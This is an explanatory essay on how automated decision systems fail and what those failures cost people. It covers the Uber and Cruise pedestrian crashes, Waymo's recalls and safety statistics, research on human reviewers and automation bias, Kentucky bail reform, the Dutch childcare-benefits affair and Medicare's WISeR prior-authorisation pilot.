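| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
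| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software needed at least two positions to work out which way the woman was moving, but whenever her label changed, it discarded the earlier ones and treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. If a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like a car or a cyclist, but she was walking across it. Discarding the earlier positions was a fixed rule chosen by Uber's designers rather than something a model had learned. The designers also hadn't allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

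The car had room to stop. It was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, stopping from its speed at that moment would have taken about 42 metres (26 while the braking force built up and 16 at full force).

The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the woman would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The safety driver got no warning when the delay began. If a crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph, having slowed to that speed mainly because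 its route turned right at the next junction.

Uber had in effect set a high threshold to avoid false positives and relied on the safety driver to deal with false negatives. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real car might have done worse. The simulation is still a good argument for a simple, independent braking system that can limit the harm when the main software fails. After the crash, Uber left Volvo's braking on, let its own software brake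 hard to make a crash less severe, and kept an object's history when its label changed.

### San Francisco, 2023

A fallback is the safe procedure a system switches to when it can no longer perform its task. A driverless car's fallback usually aims for a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. On 2 October 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, dragged a woman along the road while trying to make such a stop.

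*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Neither report is fully independent, and Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors.

The woman was crossing against the signal. While she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up by about 8 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. She walked into the next lane and stopped there because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in that lane hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the driver fled.

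Cruise's software had predicted paths for the woman and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility that they might collide. After the other car hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and immediate braking would have avoided her. The software sent the brake command about half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

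A Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over out of traffic because its software had misread the collision as a side impact. The car dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with serious injuries. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent blamed the software for misjudging where she was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

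Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, but conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Quinn Emanuel emphasised that none of this would have happened if the other driver hadn't hit the woman first. Koopman accepts that but argues that driverless cars must respond reasonably to nearly all dangers that other people create. He thinks the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before it moved again.

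California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told regulators about the dragging when they met the morning after the crash, as Cruise later reported. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles and told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that with the update the car would have stayed where it was.

### Why one fallback isn't enough

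Staying still is the right response after hitting someone, but it can cause problems in other situations. Driverless taxis run by Alphabet's company Waymo froze and blocked other cars when a power failure put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, according to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). On faster roads, however, Waymo's cars could slow down but fail to stop for floodwater that was too deep to cross. After an incident in April 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

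Asking a person for help isn't always safe. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that correctly stopped in January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car checked with a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

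Later that month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. This time the fallback worked much as Koopman recommends. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote assistant called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

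### School buses and a software update

The Austin bus incident was one of many. In a recall report filed with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced an earlier group of these incidents to a software update. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes caused a car that had stopped for a school bus to classify itself as an obstruction and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The report doesn't specify whether the new method was a learned model.

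The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. The fault came from combining the feature with the new predictions, so testing each part separately could have missed it.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by late November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) and 23 by late January (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*).

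Waymo says that none of these incidents caused a collision and that its cars do better around school buses than people do. It told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. That total can't show whether Waymo's cars do better, because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped school buses it encountered.

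### Construction zones and other recalls

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A fault in one piece of software can show up in many places at once, as it can with hiring models that many employers share.

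Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating them in June and returned to freeways on 25 June. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November, California barred its cars from freeways because of a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo suspended freeway driving across the US. Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes before it had finished the remedy, so the June update evidently hadn't covered every case. It filed a separate recall after a collision in which a car was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

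NHTSA also opened an investigation into Tesla's self-driving technology after 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

In all these Waymo cases, the federal regulator acted after the problem had appeared on public roads. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB had recommended that NHTSA require safety self-assessments from companies that were testing automated cars or planned to, and NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the recommendation. The NTSB can only recommend such a rule, because it has no power to enforce safety standards. California took the strongest measures against Cruise and Waymo, the permit suspension and the freeway ban.

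### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo also publishes the best current evidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven more than 220 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo (2026) compared the number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It counted every crash involving its cars, regardless of who was at fault.

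Waymo reports that its cars had 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) estimates 45 fewer and also gives the differences for less severe crashes. Dividing each difference by the corresponding percentage reduction gives the approximate number of crashes expected from human drivers, and subtracting the difference from that number gives Waymo's.

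| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 47 | about 50 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 306 | about 373 | about 67 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | about 862 | about 155 |

Three crashes is a small number, so even if the human benchmark were exactly right, chance alone would leave a 95% range of roughly 82% to 99% for the reduction in serious crashes. The low end of that range would still be a large improvement, and the figures for all injuries are based on many more crashes.

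The main objection is that Waymo did the analysis itself, though a journal accepted an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles, in which Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company must also report crashes to federal authorities, so it can't just leave out the bad ones. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, so its comparison doesn't establish how safe the cars are on freeways, where the construction-zone incidents happened. Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that happened not to hurt anyone, such as passing a school bus.

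The comparison with human drivers also depends on which human driver is the benchmark. An average crash rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a system can beat it and still do worse than a careful driver in some situations. Waymo says its car in Santa Monica braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that's right, the car's fast reaction made the collision much less severe. But a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at those hours.

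### The rule of three

Waymo's figure for the most serious crashes combines deaths and injuries. Deaths alone are so rare that even a record of no deaths proves little until the cars have driven a very long way.

Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

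(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If a system makes no errors in 300 cases, its true error rate could still be about 1%.

For driving, treat each mile as a trial and use 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, an older average for US roads. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher, it would have to drive

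3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Waymo had covered 80% of that distance by the end of March 2026. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so at that pace it would have passed 275 million in about July.

That distance is enough only if nobody died. One fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To show that the cars have at most half the average death rate, Waymo would need about 550 million miles without a death. The average includes rural roads and freeways, so it isn't quite the right benchmark for city streets.

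A more serious problem is that the rule holds only if the system stays the same. At 4 million miles a week, driving 275 million miles takes well over a year, but the software with the school-bus fault was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it. Miles driven with older versions are still some evidence about a new version, because much of the software carries over, but they can't rule out a fault that the new version introduces.

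Testing takes less time when the situation is more common. Suppose Waymo's cars encounter 5,000 stopped school buses a week. Six weeks without a violation would be 30,000 successes in a row, enough to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. CBS News reported that Waymo's cars committed at least four violations in Austin between the November 2025 update and late January.

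## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Decisions about benefit claims or bail can usually wait for a person to review them, unlike a driverless car's decisions. Organisations that use algorithms for such decisions often have a person make the final decision, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Human review reduces mistakes only if reviewers correct more of them than they add.

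Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of those mistakes, which leaves 20. If she also overturns 5% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds about 48 new mistakes, and the total rises from 50 to about 68. In general, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s

where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of its correct decisions that she spoils. In this example, she does more harm than good if she spoils over 3.2% of the correct decisions. If the system were wrong only 1% of the time, the limit would be 0.6%, so a more accurate system leaves the reviewer less room for mistakes of her own. The formula counts all mistakes equally. An agency that worries most about wrongful refusals might still want a reviewer who prevents those and lets some undeserved payments through.

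### What a reviewer needs

To correct a system, a reviewer needs time to examine the case, information that the system didn't use, authority to overrule it, and a reason to use that authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers should train on cases with known errors, and that when managers count how many cases reviewers finish, overruling the system shouldn't damage a reviewer's career.

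Reviewers can lack the time, the independent information or the knowledge of the model's role that they need to catch its mistakes. Judges in Kentucky set bail within a few minutes, over the phone. A reviewer who sees only the model's input data will struggle to notice that the data are wrong. DWP's reviewers look at the claim themselves, but they don't know that a model selected it, so they can't watch for the model's typical mistakes.

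A reviewer may also have the formal authority to depart from a recommendation but be blamed for using it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after setting low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime. People objected partly because the bail didn't fit the defendant's risk assessment. An official who follows the assessment can at least point to it when something goes wrong.

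### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence should have stopped them. It can lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, or to overlook an illness because the system raised no alarm. The opposite is undue distrust, in which people reject good advice, for example because they once saw the system make a mistake.

Professional experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

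| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Language models can have a similar effect. A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

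The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. The tool was also wrong in half the cases, which is unrealistic, though rarer errors might be even harder to notice.

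Physicians can also gain too little from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The physicians with access left most of the possible benefit unused, though it is unclear from the scores whether they rejected good answers or asked poor questions.

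Reviewers therefore need to recognise which outputs are wrong, and an agency can't solve that problem by telling them to trust the system more or less. More trust might have helped the physicians in the 2024 trial, if they were rejecting good answers, but it would probably have worsened the decisions of the doctors who received flawed advice.

Doctors in real clinics may behave differently than in these tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that the doctors didn't simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

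### The admissions experiment

The strongest evidence that reviewers can resist an arbitrary score comes from college admissions. Two equally accurate models often disagree about the same person, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such disagreement changes the final decision. The researchers worked with a selective US university that had lost a major source of information when standardised tests became optional during the pandemic. The university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on a machine-learning model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission.

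The researchers built two models by the same method but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. On later applicants, the models' AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.82. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers would see, and the officers didn't know which model had produced it. Nobody could tell in advance which model was better, so the researchers weren't deliberately showing officers a worse score, which would have been unethical.

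The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%. These applicants' chance of admission was only 0.42 percentage points higher when the officers saw the higher of their two scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the 95% range is about −0.2 to 1.1 points). If the officers had relied heavily on the scores, the difference would have been noticeably larger. The effect didn't grow consistently with the gap between the two scores, and there was no overall benefit among applicants who had received a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

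Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers were largely insensitive to the choice of model. That is fair in absolute terms, but only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a rise from 4.0% to 4.4% improves an applicant's chances by a tenth. The top of the range would improve them by more than a quarter. The experiment shows that the score doesn't decide most cases, but it could still have a modest effect on borderline applicants.

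The study also doesn't show how the officers used the scores. They may have ignored the scores, or considered them but disregarded small differences. Applicants with higher displayed scores were more likely to be admitted, which the researchers treat as a sign that the scores mattered. But the models predicted admission from past decisions, so this pattern would appear even if no officer had looked at a score.

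Conditions for human review at the university were unusually good. The officers were experienced and read full files, including recommendation letters that the models never received. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention and didn't use a cut-off to advance or eliminate anyone. Officers who see only a summary, or who must justify every departure from a score, might behave differently. The experiment also tested whether arbitrary differences between reasonable scores affected officers' decisions, which is an easier test than whether officers catch a badly wrong score.

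### Monitors who missed the worst advice

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people catch large errors. The 292 participants, most of them students, predicted American high-school students' maths test results from nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. Participants received an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and 184 of them could adjust it.

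Participants who could adjust the estimates changed 64% of those with smaller errors, but only 60% of those that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles. When they adjusted a badly wrong estimate, they also changed it by less than they changed the others. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who had to accept the estimates unchanged.

These differences are small, and the participants had little chance of succeeding at the task. A large error usually meant that a student had done much better or worse than her profile suggested, and the participants had only the profile. Even a careful reviewer can't find such errors without independent information.

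Letting people adjust the estimates also raised their willingness to use the algorithm by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in the result. A human reviewer can therefore make a system more acceptable but slightly less accurate.

### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's bail reform shows that a recommendation can change decisions without giving the decision-maker new information. Court staff calculated each defendant's risk level using a checklist, with points based on a statistical model of past cases. Judges could already learn this level before June 2011, when a new law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. The law didn't change how staff calculated the risk.

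For low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. Part of the increase may have come from the law requiring judges to consider the risk level, which some hadn't done before. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. Judges were probably more lenient because, if a released defendant committed a crime, they could defend their decision by saying they had followed the recommendation.

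Judges could still overrule the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", and they often did. At the rates above, roughly half of the defendants for whom the law recommended lenient bail didn't get it. An earlier study by Albright, which Lee and colleagues describe, found that judges overruled the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Racial disparities in pretrial detention grew as a result.

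The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by 2016, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*. The American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tool. Releases without bail can rise without lowering the incarceration rate, because some of those defendants would have posted bail and gone home anyway.

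A judge can be right to overrule a tool, because the judge may have aims that the tool leaves out. In Virginia, judges gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high risk scores. A young person may be more likely to reoffend and still deserve less punishment. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Virginia judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, which is much harder to defend.

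### Child-welfare hotlines

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reviewers reduced racial disparities. Staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect use a predictive tool to help decide which reports to investigate. If they had followed the tool alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward would have been 20%, according to research that Lee and colleagues cite. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9%. A smaller gap doesn't prove the decisions were more accurate, since the right size of the gap depends on how many children in each group were in danger.

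*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that hotline staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. The calls probably helped, since a caller can describe an incident that isn't in any database.

### When a human in the loop is a safeguard

Access to independent information seems to be the most important difference between the cases where human review worked and those where it didn't. The admissions officers had letters and the hotline staff had calls, while the students predicting test results had only the model's inputs. But independent information isn't enough, because the radiologists could see every mammogram and still followed wrong suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. The radiologists also received a specific answer,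 whereas the admissions officers received a rough signal that left the decision open.

The choice of reviewer matters too. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

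These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in many ways. Lee and colleagues, for example, didn't vary the university's procedures, so they can't tell which procedures protected applicants. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that human review is a safeguard by default. Michigan's staff took part in thousands of unemployment fraud findings, and nearly half were wrong. An agency that relies on human review should have to show that its reviewers catch errors under their actual working conditions.

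How often reviewers agree with a system is a poor measure of how well they catch its errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges followed one pretrial tool's recommendations 70% of the time. They may have reached many of the same decisions without it. In a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. High agreement can mean that reviewers defer to the system or that the system is usually right, and frequent overruling can mean good judgement or prejudice. To tell these apart, an agency has to check the decisions against what later turned out to be true, or use cases whose answers it already knows.

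### Changes that help reviewers

The best recent evidence for a remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 doctors. The doctors evaluated six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on the average judgement of three other language models.

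The warnings raised scores for diagnostic reasoning by 7.6 percentage points, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half of the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and doctors. Because doctors received all the cues together, the result doesn't show which cues helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. It may work well for errors that researchers insert but badly for errors that language models share. In those cases, a green light could make a doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

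Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes another approach, cognitive forcing, in which the interface prompts people to think more carefully about a case before they accept the advice, but the paper doesn't give effect sizes.

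Training can help, but the trial in Pakistan showed that a short course on AI is not enough. Expertise in the task may help more. In a simulation with 20 breast-imaging residents (*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*), more advanced training was associated with 91% lower odds of being swayed by a language model. With so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller.

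An agency can also choose whether to give reviewers a prediction or a recommendation. Kentucky's 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions near the cut-off, one of the largest effects in this research, came from adding a recommendation to a risk level that judges could already see. Albright cites a similar case at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time. A recommendation helps if the policy behind it is sound and officials would otherwise be too afraid of blame to follow it. But if the recommendation is often wrong, that protection from blame also gives reviewers a reason not to correct its mistakes.

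## What errors cost the affected person, and how they are corrected

When a reviewer misses a wrong decision, the affected person bears its effects until someone corrects it, which may never happen. The harm depends on how much she loses, how long the loss lasts, whether anyone can undo it, what further problems it causes, and whether she can notice and contest the error, none of which an error rate measures.

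### The same error rate in three systems

Suppose three systems each make 1,000 decisions and get 5% of them wrong. Each makes 50 errors, but the consequences are very different.

| | Film recommendation | Loan refusal | Benefit stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A dull evening | A lost purchase, or a costlier loan elsewhere | No money for rent or food |
| Duration | Until she turns the film off | Until another lender accepts her | Until the agency restores the payments |
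| Reversibility | Nothing to undo | Usually possible, unless somebody else has bought the house | Back payments return the money but not a lost home |
| Knock-on harm | Almost none | Delayed plans, perhaps expensive debt | Arrears, debt, eviction, illness |
| Noticing and contesting | She can see the mistake and ignore it | She sees the refusal but may not learn the real reason | She sees that payments stopped, but the agency holds the records |

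The harm from wrongly stopping a benefit also grows with time. A woman with £500 in savings who loses a benefit of £800 a month will use up her savings in the first month. By the third she is behind on her rent, and her landlord may have begun to evict her. Even if the agency then pays back the full £2,400, she may still lose her home. An agency that corrects its mistakes within a week therefore does much less harm than one that takes three months, even if both have the same error rate.

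Some corrections come too late to help, though appeal statistics would still count them as errors corrected. In 2009, Indiana's automated welfare system cut off Omega Young's benefits because she had missed an appointment while in hospital with cancer. She won her appeal the day after she died, according to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian.

Errors in a person's favour can hurt her too. If an agency pays too much and asks for the money back years later, she will probably have spent it. Dutch parents faced this risk every year.

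### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents cover part of the cost themselves. The tax administration, which ran the scheme, worked out the final amount later and reclaimed any excess. A machine-learning model helped it choose whom to check for fraud, but officials and the law caused most of the harm.

From 2013, the tax administration scored applications with a risk classification model that learned from past applications, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship as an input, and that officials got no explanation for high scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

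A check alone wouldn't necessarily have ruined anyone, but a fraud team also investigated whole childminding agencies and treated their customers as suspects. In 2014, officials stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same agency. They asked parents for more and more documents, often without telling them what was missing.

Under the law, small faults then led to large debts. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 in a year, the benefit covered €10,000, and a parent could prove that she had paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. A proportionate rule would have reduced her benefit by about €420. The tax administration instead demanded the whole €10,000 back. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019, so a parent could appeal to it and still lose.

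Many parents ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Officials also refused an ordinary repayment plan to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. Families lost homes and jobs, and some relationships broke down. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 2,000 children of affected parents who had been in care at some point since 2015. In a 2022 comparison, it found that child-protection measures were about as common among similar families outside the affair, so the count doesn't show how many children were taken away because of the debts.

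The number of victims doesn't measure the model's error rate, because the injustice began years before the model was used and officials found many of the families through investigations of childminding agencies. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly treated. Nearly 70,000 had applied for compensation by the end of 2023, when registration closed, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

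In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the 2014 operation, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, advised that the administration had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors didn't follow the advice. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents, and the government resigned the following month.

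Recognised parents receive at least €30,000 and relief from many of their debts, and their children receive smaller sums. Parents with greater losses can claim more, but these claims have taken much longer. In 2025 the government planned to finish them around the end of 2027. Palmen became the minister responsible for the compensation in December 2024, more than seven years after she wrote her advice.

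### Medicare's WISeR programme

Dutch officials had no personal stake in finding fraud, but a US health programme pays companies for refusals. Traditional Medicare, the public insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled, used to require advance approval for only a few services. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

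For 13 services, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, doctors in those states must now either request approval or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. One private company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS promises a decision within three days in most cases, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient.

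CMS has a real problem with spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds. Medicare's spending on them rose by nearly 700% in two years, and the health department's inspector general warned of major concerns about fraud, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). Skin substitutes made up 83% of the US$12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services in 2024, according to figures from the health-policy organisation KFF reported in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. But many of the complaints concern pain treatments, which the programme also covers and which account for far less of the spending.

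Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company receives a share of what Medicare would on average have spent on the service for each qualifying refusal. CMS adjusts the payment for accuracy and speed, and pays nothing if the refusal is overturned on resubmission or appeal. CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article from an advocacy group that opposes the programme.

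CMS replies that a licensed clinician must review every refusal and that its auditors check the companies' decisions. A doctor can resubmit a request any number of times at the company's expense, and the company gets at most one payment per patient for a service. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

These safeguards are weaker than they look. A low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, according to records published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group that sued CMS to get them. Losing payment for overturned refusals is a stronger penalty, but it depends on somebody contesting the refusals. If a company wrongly refuses 100 requests and doctors get 30 of the refusals overturned, it can still be paid for the other 70 unless an audit finds them.

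The patients who most need a formal appeal may also be unable to file one. CMS describes appeal rights for denied claims, and a claim exists only after a doctor has provided the service, so a patient who can't risk having to pay for the treatment herself never has a denied claim to appeal. Before treatment, the doctor can resubmit the request and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company.

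### What the WISeR records show

The first records cover about the first three months of the programme. Companies missed the 72-hour deadline for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved.

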